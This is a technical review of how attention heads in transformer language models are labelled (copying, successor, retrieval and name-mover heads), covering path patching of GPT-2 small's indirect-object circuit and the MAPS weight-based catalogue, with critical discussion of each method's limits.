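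Some later descriptions of the score are misleading. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) applies the formula to the QK and OV matrices of a two-head model and calls the result the fraction of positive eigenvalues. One of its reported values is −0.65, but a fraction of eigenvalues can't be negative. Because the formula weights eigenvalues by magnitude, a head with eigenvalues 10, −1, −1 and −1 scores 7/13, or about 0.54, even though three of the four are negative.

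*ReDeEP* (2024) uses copying heads to detect made-up answers in systems that look up documents. It replaces the eigenvalues with an estimate based on the trace, on the grounds that eigenvalues take too much computation in large models. The same four numbers are a problem for this estimate too, because their trace is 7, which would suggest mostly positive eigenvalues under *ReDeEP*'s method. The estimate also seems unnecessary. The token matrix is a product of thin matrices, and multiplying them in the reverse order gives a matrix with the same non-zero eigenvalues that is only as wide as the head, often 64 or 128. Elhage and colleagues had used this shortcut earlier.

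### Scores from outputs

The eigenvalue score uses only the weights. Olsson and colleagues, who needed to compare heads in models with up to 40 layers, instead ran the models on random tokens and measured how much each head's output raised the logits of the tokens it attended to. In small attention-only models, the results correlated well with the eigenvalue score.

According to a correction to the paper, Olsson and colleagues computed this output-based score by passing the changes in logits through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so a drop in one token's logit doesn't cancel out a rise in another's. They also left out the start token by mistake. As a result, some heads that match repeated sequences in real text got unusually low scores, perhaps because they could no longer attend to the token they attend to by default.

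Wang and colleagues used a narrower test to check that GPT-2 small's name movers copy names in general, not only "Mary" in the sentences they had studied. They took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer, applied the head's OV matrix and then the unembedding, and checked whether the name's logit was among the five highest. The copy score is the proportion of 1,000 samples that pass. All three name movers scored above 95%, while the average head scored below 20%.

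For negative name movers, Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of the OV matrix and found the name among the top five tokens 98% of the time, against 12% for an average head. With 50,000 tokens, chance would put it there about 0.01% of the time, so even the average head suppresses names far more often than a random matrix would. Comparing a head with others in the same model is therefore more informative than comparing it with chance.

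The same head can score high on one of these tests and low on another. A head that copies only names could get 100% on Wang and colleagues' test and a low score on random tokens, few of which are names. A head that would copy any token but nearly always attends to the start of the text could do well on both weight-based scores and badly on the output-based one. On the two-token matrix above, a version of Wang and colleagues' test that accepts only the top logit would give 50%, because only the second token passes. I would trust this kind of test more than the eigenvalue score to identify which tokens a head copies, provided the tokens tested are the ones the label covers.

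### Successor heads

Gould and colleagues tested whether a head maps a token to the next one in a sequence, rather than whether it copies the token. They collected tokens from eight ordered sequences: the numerals 1 to 200, number words up to "twenty", "first" to "tenth", the days and months with their abbreviations, and the letters of the alphabet. For each token, they calculated its row of the head's effective OV circuit and checked whether the next token in the sequence got a higher value than every other token in that sequence. For "Monday", the value for "Tuesday" had to be higher than the values for the other six days. A head is a successor head if it passes this test for more than half of the tokens.

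By this standard, they found successor heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. The standard is less demanding than it sounds. Numerals make up about two thirds of the listed tokens, so a head that could increment only numerals might qualify. It also compares "Tuesday" only with other days, so a head could raise "the" much more than "Tuesday" and still pass. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) avoids the second problem by adapting Wang and colleagues' copy score to require the successor to be among the top five logits in the whole vocabulary. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) uses both copying and succession scores to track components through training and across model sizes.

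A head could pass Gould and colleagues' test by storing a separate pair for each token, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday" and "1" to "2". To check, they studied head 12.0, the highest-scoring head in Pythia-1.4B. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the first MLP layer's output to break each activation down into a small number of active features. Numerals with the same last digit tended to depend on the same feature. Applying the head's OV weights to one of these features alone gave the highest logits to numerals whose last digit was one higher.

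The features also carried over to other sequences. A linear classifier trained on numerals to predict the last digit was right on 94 of 102 tokens from the other seven sequences (the right answer for "February", for example, is 2). This is good evidence that the head uses a shared representation of order and not just a list of pairs.

The evidence that the head applies a complete rule for finding the next item in a sequence is weaker. Gould and colleagues also built artificial representations by combining the position of one token with the sequence of another, such as the "2" in "February" with the days of the week. The model's unembedding decoded held-out combinations correctly every time, but the successor head did not always produce the next token from them. The head also does other things, such as completing acronyms, so "successor head" describes only its effect on a chosen set of tokens.

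### What the token matrix leaves out

All of these scores describe a head's output by the words it makes more or less likely. This works well for heads in the last few layers, whose output goes almost directly to the unembedding, but early heads often write information for later components. In the Mary-and-John circuit, duplicate-token heads write the position of a name's earlier occurrence, and no word in the vocabulary stands for that position. The previous-token heads in Redwood's small models write information that a later head uses in its keys, so their token matrices might show no copying.

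The token matrix leaves out most of what earlier layers have added to the embedding, which is a problem for later heads. *Copy Suppression* therefore checked its reading of head 10.7's weights against web text. In 78.24% of cases where the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most.

The matrix also doesn't show when the head attends to a token. A name mover has a high copy score for both "John" and "Mary", and other heads have to direct its attention to the right name. Elhage and colleagues found that this separation between where a head attends and what it writes causes errors in one-layer models. If a head attending to "keep" raises "mind" to complete "keep in mind" and "bay" to complete "keep at bay", it also has to promote "keep in bay" and "keep at mind", because the row for "keep" is the same whether the head attends from "in"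 or "at".

### Retrieval heads

Some labels therefore combine attention with copying. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that fetch facts from long texts. They hid a sentence, the "needle", in unrelated text of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and asked the model a question that it could answer only by repeating the needle. A head gets credit for a needle token if that token receives more of the head's attention than any other and the model is generating the same token at that moment. If $k$ is the set of needle tokens and $g_h$ the set that head $h$ gets credit for, then

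$$\text{retrieval score} = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head that gets credit for 9 tokens of a 10-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model and called a head a retrieval head if its average was at least 0.1. In models from four families, only about 3% to 6% of heads met this threshold. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) uses essentially the same definition to choose which heads to optimise for long texts.

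The retrieval score records whether a head attended to a token while the whole model produced that token. It doesn't use the head's output, although Wu and colleagues describe it as measuring how often a head copies and pastes. If the model answers "Mary" despite a negative name mover that attends to "Mary", that head gets the same score as one that helped. A high retrieval score therefore supports a claim about what the head does only alongside a copy score or a measurement of the head's effect on the logits.

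The masking experiments, which switch off chosen heads while the model runs, do show that these heads matter. Masking the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of the total, brought every model's score on the needle test below 50, while masking random heads lowered scores much less. If the needle was a recommendation to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park, a model with some retrieval heads masked might mention the sandwich but omit the park, and a model with all of them masked might answer with the Golden Gate Bridge instead. On questions about recent news articles, masking retrieval heads reduced the F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, by up to 23.1%.

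Masking random heads is a weak control, because the retrieval heads could be more important for everything. Wu and colleagues' reasoning tests help to rule this out. Masking retrieval heads made little difference when Mistral-7B had to answer immediately, but it hurt performance considerably when the model wrote out its reasoning first, which requires going back to the question and to earlier steps. The damage is therefore at least partly specific to using information from the text.

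### Retrieval across languages

Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, repeated the search for retrieval heads in English, German, Chinese, Swahili and Afrikaans. Of the heads that qualified in at least one language, the share that qualified in all five was 57.6% in Qwen2.5-7B, 45.9% in Llama 3.1-8B and 41.5% in Phi-3.5. However, they used a threshold of 0.01, which they attribute to Wu and colleagues, who used 0.1. At the lower threshold, 18% to 26% of heads, depending on the model, qualified in at least one language, so the percentages describe a much larger and more loosely defined group than the original retrieval heads.

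Patel and colleagues also defined "retrieval-transition heads" for cases where the model answers in a different language from the text. In most of these tests, the needle was in English and the answer was not. A head scored when it attended most to the English word whose translation the model was producing. Another language model matched words to their translations, with a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.89 against human annotation. In Qwen2.5-7B, only 2 of the top 15 transition heads for German were also among the top 15 retrieval heads.

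They then masked 25 heads at a time and tested the models on school-level maths problems, averaging accuracy over four languages:

| Heads masked | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7% | 60.7% |
| Random | 23.3% | 52.0% |
| Retrieval | 19.7% | 38.9% |
| Retrieval-transition | 7.7% | 6.7% |

The transition heads clearly matter, but the question and answer in these problems were in the same language, so the model didn't have to translate. In English alone, Llama's accuracy fell from 73.2% to 3.6%. Patel and colleagues think these heads connect a shared internal representation to the language of the answer. A more general breakdown could explain some of the damage. Among the questions Qwen got wrong under both kinds of masking on a separate German multiple-choice benchmark, it produced incoherent text on 64% with transition heads masked and 13% with retrieval heads masked.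 To show that a head maps English words to German ones, one would also want to see that "dog" raises "Hund" in its output.

### Copying a name exactly

A model may fail to repeat a token even when one of its heads attends to that token and has a copying OV matrix. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (September 2026), He, Liu and colleagues studied this in Qwen3-8B, using prompts such as "Einstein is my friend" followed by a question about the friend's name. They worked with groups of layers, with 32 heads per layer, so their results do not identify individual copying heads.

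In the first experiment, the position producing the answer could get information about the name only within a window of 8, 10 or 12 consecutive layers. The model never produced the name when the window was in the first half of its 36 layers. It did when the window was in the second half, especially around layer 20 or near the end, though layers around 24 added little. Blocking attention to the name in the layers around 20 and near the end also caused the most failures, so these two groups of layers appear to be sufficient and necessary for producing the name.

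"Sufficient" has a fairly narrow meaning here. He and colleagues used one-token names and excluded examples that already failed when the surrounding words could not attend to the name. They accepted any correct way of referring to the person, so "Albert" counted for "Einstein". Early layers still contributed indirectly. Success generally rose when layers outside the window could attend to the name's position, even though that position then contained someone else's name.

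A second experiment stopped the surrounding words from attending to the name but let the answering position attend to it in every layer. The model then gave a different form of the right name almost half the time, such as "George" for "Orwell". In two of the five prompt templates, it often gave a wrong answer instead, including "Mouse" for "Nobel" in a prompt that listed a mouse. Attention to the name in late layers had dropped sharply in those two templates, and restoring it brought back a correct form of the name in almost every case.

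He et al. tested whether the surrounding words held copies of the name that the answering position could use. They let the answering position attend to those words but not to the name, and almost every answer was wrong. A closely related description such as "a physicist" sometimes carried enough information to recover "Einstein", but "a human" hardly helped.

In the other three templates, attention to the name changed little, if at all, yet the model still often lost the name's exact form. Later words in a prompt can't alter the vectors at the name's position, so the late heads were presumably moving much the same information as before. Any copying score calculated from their weights would be identical in both conditions.

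## Labels read from a head's place in a circuit

A name-copying head depends on other heads to direct its attention to the right name. Attention scores and OV matrices describe one head at a time, so naming a head for its part in a larger computation requires testing the connections between heads. The best-known example is still the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues call it indirect object identification because the answer, "Mary", is the indirect object of the last clause. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

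Three steps would solve the task: list the names in the sentence, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining name. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 heads carry out roughly this procedure.

### How path patching works

Path patching needs two versions of a sentence. One is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The other has the same wording but three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to", so no name repeats. To test whether some head affects a receiver, such as the queries of the name movers, the researcher runs the model four times:

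1. Run it on the three-name sentence and store the head's output.
2. Run it on the original sentence and store every head's output.
3. Run it on the original again, but give the head its output from the three-name sentence and hold all the other heads at their original outputs. Record what the receiver now computes.
4. Run it on the original once more, changing only the receiver to the recorded value. Let everything after the receiver respond, and measure the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".

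The third run holds the other heads fixed so that the head cannot affect the receiver through another head. The MLPs can still change, so the effect may pass through them. If the logit difference drops a lot on average, the receiver depends on something the head supplies in the original sentence but not in the three-name one.

### One sentence through the circuit

Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backwards, so they found the name movers first and the previous-token heads last. The table instead follows the order in which information moves through the model.

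| Class | Heads | Acts at | Attends mainly to | Feeds into |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | keys of induction heads |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | S-inhibition heads |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | S-inhibition heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" (last word) | second "John" | queries of name movers |
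| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" (last word) | "Mary" | logits |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" (last word) | "Mary" | logits |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" (last word) | varies | logits |

The previous-token heads write information at "went" about the "John" just before it. Their role label comes from path patching into the induction heads' keys.

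At the second "John", path patching into the values of the S-inhibition heads found four heads with a clear negative effect on the logit difference. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend to the first "John", while 5.5 and 6.9 attend to "went". The causal result was the same for all four, so Wang and colleagues used only the attention patterns to label the first pair "duplicate-token" heads and the second pair "induction" heads. Path patching into the S-inhibition heads' keys found three more heads. Their attention is messier (5.8 puts less than 0.1 of its attention on "went"), so the paper calls them "fuzzy" members of the two classes.

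At the final "to", the S-inhibition heads give the second "John" an average attention weight of 0.51. When path patching changed what all four contribute to the name movers' queries, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". To find out what the S-inhibition heads write, Wang and colleagues took their outputs from altered sentences. Some alterations changed which name occurred twice, and others changed where its first occurrence stood. The resulting logit difference was close to

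$$2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

Here $p$ is 1 if the heads carry the correct position for the first "John" and −1 if they carry the position of "Mary". The variable $t$ is 1 if they carry the right repeated name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name. With the wrong position and the right name, the formula gives −1.32 and the measured value was −0.99, so the model preferred "John". Position therefore affects the logit difference more than the name does. The position information also seems to be relative, because taking the heads' outputs from sentences with longer openings left the logit difference unchanged.

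The three name movers got their role from path patching straight to the logits, where changing any of them greatly reduced the logit difference. Their average attention weight on "Mary" was 0.59, and the more they attended to a name, the more their output favoured it (a correlation above 0.81). Changing 10.7 or 11.10 in the same test raised the logit difference, so these heads are called "negative" name movers. Wang and colleagues speculate that they reduce the model's confidence in case it is wrong, though later work on 10.7 describes it as a copy suppressor.

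Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers while checking for heads they had missed. Removing all three name movers at once lowered the logit difference by only 5%. With those heads removed, they repeated the path patching to the logits and labelled eight heads "backup name movers". These were heads outside the other classes with an effect above 2%, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary.

### How complete is the circuit?

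Wang and colleagues set three standards for the circuit as a whole. The first is *faithfulness*, which requires the circuit alone to perform about as well as the model. The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, or 87% of it. This test kept all the MLPs in place, and they affect the result. Removing every MLP after the first layer lowered the logit difference to −1.1.

Faithfulness can miss half a mechanism. Suppose a model has two parallel routes to the answer and either one is enough. A circuit with only one route would be perfectly faithful, but if you removed that route from both the circuit and the model, the circuit would fail and the model would carry on. *Completeness* generalises this test. Write $F(X)$ for the average logit difference when only the components in $X$ work normally, $M$ for the model and $C$ for the circuit. The circuit is complete if, for every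 set $K$ of its heads,

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

is small. The gap was small when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes. A greedy search for bad cases, though, found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, almost the model's entire logit difference. One set combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head, and the researchers could not explain why removing those heads together had such an effect. The model must contain something relevant to the task that the circuit leaves out.

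*Minimality* tests whether every head is needed. A head passes if removing it matters once some set of other heads has been removed. All 26 passed, with effects of at least 1% of the original logit difference, but the weakest effects were small. Removing 9.0 or 11.9 from an already badly damaged circuit lowered the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41. The test also counts changes in either direction. The third name mover, 9.6, passed because removing it after 9.9 and 10.0 *raised* the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, although its name would lead you to expect a decrease.

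A much smaller circuit of 13 heads, with no negative, backup or fuzzy heads, had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1. It did worse than the full circuit when Wang and colleagues removed random sets or whole classes of heads, but the greedy search found similarly large gaps in both circuits. A high faithfulness score on its own is therefore weak evidence for a particular list of heads or their labels.

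### Testing the names

The induction heads in this circuit, like the duplicate-token heads, indicate that "John" has occurred before and where. In the usual account of induction, a head at the second "John" attends to "went" and raises the logit of "went". That would not help here, because the next word is "gave" and the model must eventually predict who got the drink. Wang and colleagues tested what the two classes of head supply by taking their outputs from other sentences. Changing the position information had at least 88% of the effect of making the same change to the S-inhibition heads. Using a different repeated name in the same positions had less than 8%.

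The two classes do the same job, but removing either one makes the circuit perform much worse. In one set of tests, the logit difference was 2.62 for the intact circuit, 0.60 without the duplicate-token heads, and 0.97 without the induction heads. (The intact score is lower than the 3.10 implied by the faithfulness result, so these figures are best compared with one another.) Wang and colleagues did not work out how the induction heads carry the position, and they did not check the weights of the duplicate-token heads to see whether those heads match identical tokens and copy position information. Both roles have causal support, but the mechanisms their names suggest are partly guesses.

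A different test would have given the name movers 9.6 and 9.9 a different name. On repeated random tokens, they and heads 5.5 and 6.9 are all in the top 10% of the model's heads both for attending to the induction target and for raising its logit. Someone with only those two measurements would put all four in one class. In the Mary-and-John sentence, however, the two pairs belong to different stages of the computation. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 act at the second "John" and pass information to the S-inhibition heads, which then steer 9.6 and 9.9 at the end of the sentence. Perhaps a name mover copies whatever token earlier heads have made prominent, which on random tokens happens to be the induction target, but neither test settles this.

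"Backup name mover" is an odder label, because it describes what a head does in a model whose name movers have been removed. Before the removal, four of the eight backup heads already looked much like weaker name movers. Two others attended equally to both names and copied both, and 11.2 mostly copied the first "John", the wrong answer. The sign of a head's effect can also depend on which other heads are working. After Wang and colleagues removed the name movers, negative name mover 10.7 had a positive effect on the logit difference.

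### The same heads on another task

If every task had its own circuit, learning the roles in one circuit would tell you little about those in another. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for overlap between the circuits for the name task and a task about coloured objects. In the second task, the model sees one solved example, then reads about "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter" and has to give the colour of the pencil. GPT-2 small did poorly at this, so they used GPT-2 medium, where they first found a similar circuit for the name task.

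Merullo and colleagues took the top 2% of heads at each stage of path patching. Of the 32 heads that mattered for at least one task, 25 (78%) mattered for both. The percentage depends on the cut-off, and they say they have no exact way to measure overlap. But the shared heads also do similar things in both tasks. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect that "pencil" occurs twice, and many of the same mover heads copy the answer.

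The circuits differ mainly in the middle. In the name task, inhibition heads respond to the repeated "John" by steering the movers away from it. In the colour task, "content gatherer" heads bring information about the pencil to the final position, which steers the movers towards its colour. Blocking these heads' attention to the question cut accuracy from 49.6% to 35%, about the same as picking one of the three colours at random. Blocking the same attention in randomly chosen heads made no difference.

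The inhibition heads were still active in the colour task, but they attended to right and wrong colours alike, and replacing their contribution to the movers slightly improved the logit difference. Merullo and colleagues then forced the three inhibition heads and one negative mover to attend only to the wrong colours, which raised accuracy to 93.7%. This intervention requires knowing which colours are wrong, so it is not a way to make the model better at the task. It also made the movers attend less to the wrong colours, as expected from the name circuit, and roughly tripled their contribution to the logits. The connection from inhibition heads to movers therefore works in both tasks, although the unmodified model doesn't benefit from it in the colour task.

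Similar labels can describe heads with different effects in different models. In GPT-2 small, the negative name movers work against the right answer. In GPT-2 medium, the negative mover, head 19.1, attends to the second mention of the subject and makes that name, the wrong answer, less likely. This makes it the most helpful head in the name task, as measured by path patching. In the colour task, it puts most of its attention on the first token and hardly affects the answer.

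### Changing the prompt

If "Mary was happy" is added between the trip to the store and John giving the drink, both names occur twice, so no name is left when the three-step procedure drops the repeated ones. Wang and colleagues found that similar additions made GPT-2 small prefer the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the increase.

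Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit itself on such sentences. These are the logit differences:

| Occurrences of the right name | Model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | n/a |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

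The original circuit did far better than the full model on sentences the circuit should not be able to solve. Nainani and colleagues traced this to how researchers isolate a circuit. The original circuit includes a route from the second "John" to the duplicate-token heads but none from the second "Mary", because the original sentences had no second "Mary". Averaging out everything outside the circuit therefore removes the signal that "Mary" is repeated but keeps the signal that "John" is. In the full model, duplicate-token head 3.0 responds about equally to both names. In the isolated circuit it responds much more strongly to "John", so the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers to the right answer, "Mary", only because isolating the circuit removed the signal from her name's repetition.

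When Nainani and colleagues searched from scratch for a circuit on the new sentences, they found the same 26 heads, with 10 extra connections for each additional "Mary". This is good evidence that the roles extend to longer sentences, but the label "S-inhibition head" is too narrow. These heads suppress whichever name is repeated, not just the subject (S), so Nainani and colleagues call them "inhibition heads".

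The same experiments showed that the two previous-token heads stop behaving alike after a small change in the prompt. Head 4.11 attended to the two names about equally, but 2.2 attended much more to whichever name came first in the sentence. The model also did better when the right name came first. Nainani and colleagues suggest that 2.2 helps determine which repeated name the model suppresses. Their conclusion relies heavily on attention patterns, so this second role is still tentative.

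A circuit can perform well on average and still fail badly in some cases, even on the original kind of sentence. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) paired each of 1,000 sentences with each of 1,000 replacement sentences, which supplied the activations for everything outside the circuit. For each of the million pairs, it measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the circuit's, which is zero when the two match. The divergence averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64. In the worst case, the model completed "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to" with "Tiffany", while the circuit's top answer was "them".

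That version of the test is severe because the replacement sentence could have a different place and object as well as different names. With place and object held constant, the average fell to 0.59, but the worst case was still 8.83. In one bad case, the model predicted that the necklace went to Stephen, while the circuit predicted Jacob, who was the giver. The replacement sentence also contained a Jacob. Four of the ten worst listed pairs share a name like this, so shared names probably explain some failures but not most. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that "kiss" and "necklace" did especially badly and suspect that other parts of the model become active in romantic contexts. They did not find those parts, and the gift in the original sentence is a basketball in four of the ten worst pairs from the severe test.

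In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt instead of averaging across prompts. Their method starts from a head that attends from one position to another and breaks the head's QK matrix into separate directions. The attention depends on what certain earlier components output along those directions, and the method identifies these components. They call each pair of a component and a direction a signal.

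The method sorted GPT-2 small's circuits on 3,000 prompts into two clear groups by the order of the names. Name mover 9.9 has the same role in both groups, but the signals that set its query differ so much that their similarity is negative. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and S-inhibition head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the final "to". In sentences like the Mary-and-John one, where the answer comes first, 9.9 depends on more general cues about parallel structure.

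These descriptions also suggest another way to read the name "S-inhibition". Drawing head 9.9's attention towards "Kelly" takes it away from "Jack", so "suppress the subject" and "choose the second item" can describe the same change. The descriptions warrant some caution, because one language model wrote them and another judged them. In GPT-2 small, 63% of the signals passed a statistical check that their description fitted better than chance, but only 31% did in the larger Gemma-2 2B.

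Circuits in other models did not split by name order. Pythia-160M's grouped by template wording instead, and Gemma-2 2B's did not divide cleanly by either. In mGPT, a multilingual model, Franco and colleagues found that translations of a prompt involved many of the same heads but often different signals. Two studies could therefore assign a head the same role but give different explanations of how it comes to perform that role.

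### A role on one task

A circuit role describes what a head does at a particular position. The Mary-and-John circuit includes 18% of GPT-2 small's heads but only 1.1% of its head-position pairs. Head 9.9 was labeled a name mover without regard to what it does at "store", which path patching to the logits at the last position could not have revealed.

The choice of comparison also limits what the role covers. Path patching detects only information that differs between the original sentence and the three-name version, and the logit difference compares only two names. GPT-2 small gives the right name an average probability of 49%, so something in the model must make a person's name a likely next word. A head that raised the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally would contribute to this but would get no role in this circuit.

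Within those limits, a role can be very informative. It predicts which connection to cut to make the name movers attend to the wrong name. It can also suggest what to try elsewhere, as it did when Merullo and colleagues looked for a way to repair the colour task. But *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) sensibly concludes from this work that one should assume neither reuse nor its failure in a new setting. The label "name mover at the last position of two-name sentences" is clumsy, but it is much closer to what the experiments tested than "name mover" alone.

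## From single labels to catalogues of whole models

Researchers used path patching to assign roles to 26 heads of GPT-2 small on one task. Llama-3.1 70B, released by Meta in 2024, has 80 layers of 64 heads, and tracing all 5,120 heads through many tasks would take far too long. To label every head, researchers instead run one quick measurement on each, choose a threshold, and check how many heads would pass it by chance. A person or a language model can then describe the heads that fit none of the prepared labels.

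Elhelo and Geva built the most systematic catalogue of this kind with MAPS (Mapping Attention head ParameterS). MAPS uses only a head's weights, so it labels heads by what they would write if they attended to a given token. They applied it to GPT-2 xl, Phi-2, two sizes of Pythia and two of Llama-3.1.

### Scoring heads for 20 relations

MAPS measures how well the rows $M_s$ of a head's OV token matrix reproduce a known relation, such as country to capital. If $D_R$ is a list of token pairs that express relation $R$, the relation score is

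$$\phi_R(M) = \frac{1}{|D_R|}\sum_{(s,t)\in D_R} \mathbb{1}\left[t \in \text{top-}k(M_s)\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 if $t$ is among the $k$ highest entries in row $s$ and 0 otherwise. A head that puts "Paris" in the top $k$ for "France", and does the same for half of the other listed countries, scores about 0.5. To find heads that suppress a relation, MAPS reverses the sign of the row and repeats the test.

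The 20 relations fall into four categories. Five are algorithmic (such as copying a word or giving its first letter), five concern knowledge, eight are linguistic (such as "big" to "bigger"), and two are translations from English. Elhelo and Geva set $k$ to 10 for most relations and to 1 for copying. For Llama-3.1 they used 25 and 3, because its vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens contains more variants of the same word.

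They counted a head as implementing a relation if it scored at least 15%. This is far above chance, since a given token would land in the top 10 of 50,000 only 0.02% of the time at random. But it's a low standard for calling a head a "country-to-capital head". Only 32 of the country pairs consist of single tokens in Pythia's vocabulary, so a Pythia head needs to get just five right. Some heads do much better, and the best one in Pythia 12B scores 97%. A catalogue that records only the label would list that head the same way as one that gets five pairs right.

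Elhelo and Geva checked the threshold against random matrices with the same mean and spread as the trained OV matrices in each layer. In five of the models, no random matrix passed. In GPT-2 xl, five random matrices passed, compared with 250 of the 1,200 real heads. This makes it unlikely that similar token embeddings alone produced most of the labels.

However, the random matrices, whose entries are independent, lack an important limit that real heads have. A head's OV matrix can write in only a limited number of directions because it is the product of two thin matrices. Multiplying two random thin matrices would have been a closer comparison.

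The number of heads with each label varies a lot between models:

| Relation | GPT-2 xl | Pythia 12B | Llama-3.1 8B | Llama-3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name copying | 71 | 23 | 3 | 14 |
| Country to capital | 60 | 31 | 5 | 26 |
| Adjective to comparative | 45 | 28 | 8 | 25 |
| Word to first letter | 4 | 13 | 15 | 19 |
| Word to homophone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| English to Spanish | not tested | not tested | 3 | 10 |

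The catalogue leaves untested cells blank, which makes the last row easy to misread. Too few of the Spanish pairs were single tokens in the older vocabularies, so the table gives no evidence about whether GPT-2 xl has translation heads. Like other methods based on the token matrix, MAPS also misses heads that write positions, which may partly explain why most labelled heads are in the middle and upper layers.

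### From weights to behaviour

A head's weights might encode a relation that the head doesn't apply to real text. Elhelo and Geva therefore gave the models prompts such as "This is a document about England", took each head's output at the last token, and checked whether "London" was among the tokens it raised most. They used four prompt templates and compared the resulting scores with those from the weights.

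When each head in Llama-3.1 8B could attend only to the last token, the correlation across heads was between 0.71 and 0.95 for 16 of 19 relations. This restriction makes the head do what the label assumes, so it mainly tests whether the token's embedding is still recognisable to later layers. With normal attention, most correlations in this model stayed high, but the correlation for a word's last letter fell from 0.67 to 0.36. In Pythia 6.9B, the correlation for copying fell from 0.88 to 0.45.

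Head 8.11 of GPT-2 small has a name-copying score of 0.88 when calculated from its weights. Its output score was only 0.23 on "This is a document about" followed by a name, but rose to 0.92 when the prompt gave two examples of repeating a name. The weight-based score correctly indicates that this head can copy names, but not which prompts make it do so.

The labels also carried over to longer words. Elhelo and Geva repeated the test for 11 relations with source words that the tokenizer splits into several tokens. In 53 of 64 comparisons, the correlation was higher than the single-token correlation or within 0.05 of it.

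They next removed heads and measured the models' accuracy on tasks that need the relation, such as completing "The capital of France is". They set the heads' outputs to zero at the last position of the prompt. For comparison, they removed the same number of random heads and also tested the models on control tasks involving other relations. These are some of the results for Pythia 12B:

| Relation | Heads with the label | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | After removing random heads | Control tasks, before and after |
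|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 31 | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89, 0.90 |
| Name copying | 23 | 150 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.90, 0.92 |
| Object to category | 19 | 75 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.90, 0.87 |
| Adjective to comparative | 28 | 150 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92, 0.63 |
| Copying | 9 | 150 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.95, 0.88 |

The model completely lost the ability to name capitals, while its performance on the control tasks did not change. For comparatives, some of the damage extended to other abilities.

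However, the experiment removed many more heads than MAPS had labelled. Elhelo and Geva ranked heads by relation score and removed them from the top until no heads with a score above zero remained, they reached a fixed limit, or accuracy fell to zero. For copying, they removed 150 heads, although only nine had passed the 15% threshold. The results therefore support the ranking, but we can't tell from them how much of the damage came from removing the labelled heads.

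The random heads are also a fairly weak comparison. Labelled heads are concentrated in the middle and upper layers, so removing random heads from the same layers would be a better test of whether the relation itself matters. The control tasks help with this, but in Pythia 6.9B, four of the ten relations, including both kinds of copying, had no suitable control task.

The effects were often smaller in Llama-3.1. Removing 35 heads for noun to pronoun left the 8B model's accuracy at 0.98, and removing 54 heads for English to Spanish raised it from 0.94 to 0.97. Perhaps other components can do the same work. Either way, the label "English-to-Spanish head" doesn't mean the model needs these heads to translate.

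### Heads with several labels

The share of labelled heads that passed the threshold in more than one of the four categories was 38% in GPT-2 xl, 29% in Phi-2, 20% in both Pythia models and 11% in both Llama-3.1 models. Between 20% and 36% of labelled heads suppressed at least one relation.

Elhelo and Geva suggest that each head implements more relations in smaller models. Llama-3.1 8B is an exception, with a lower share than the larger Pythia 12B. They think this may be because groups of heads in Llama-3.1 share key and value weights, and heads in the same group often have the same labels. The models also differ in vocabulary and in the value of $k$, so six models are not enough to isolate the effect of size.

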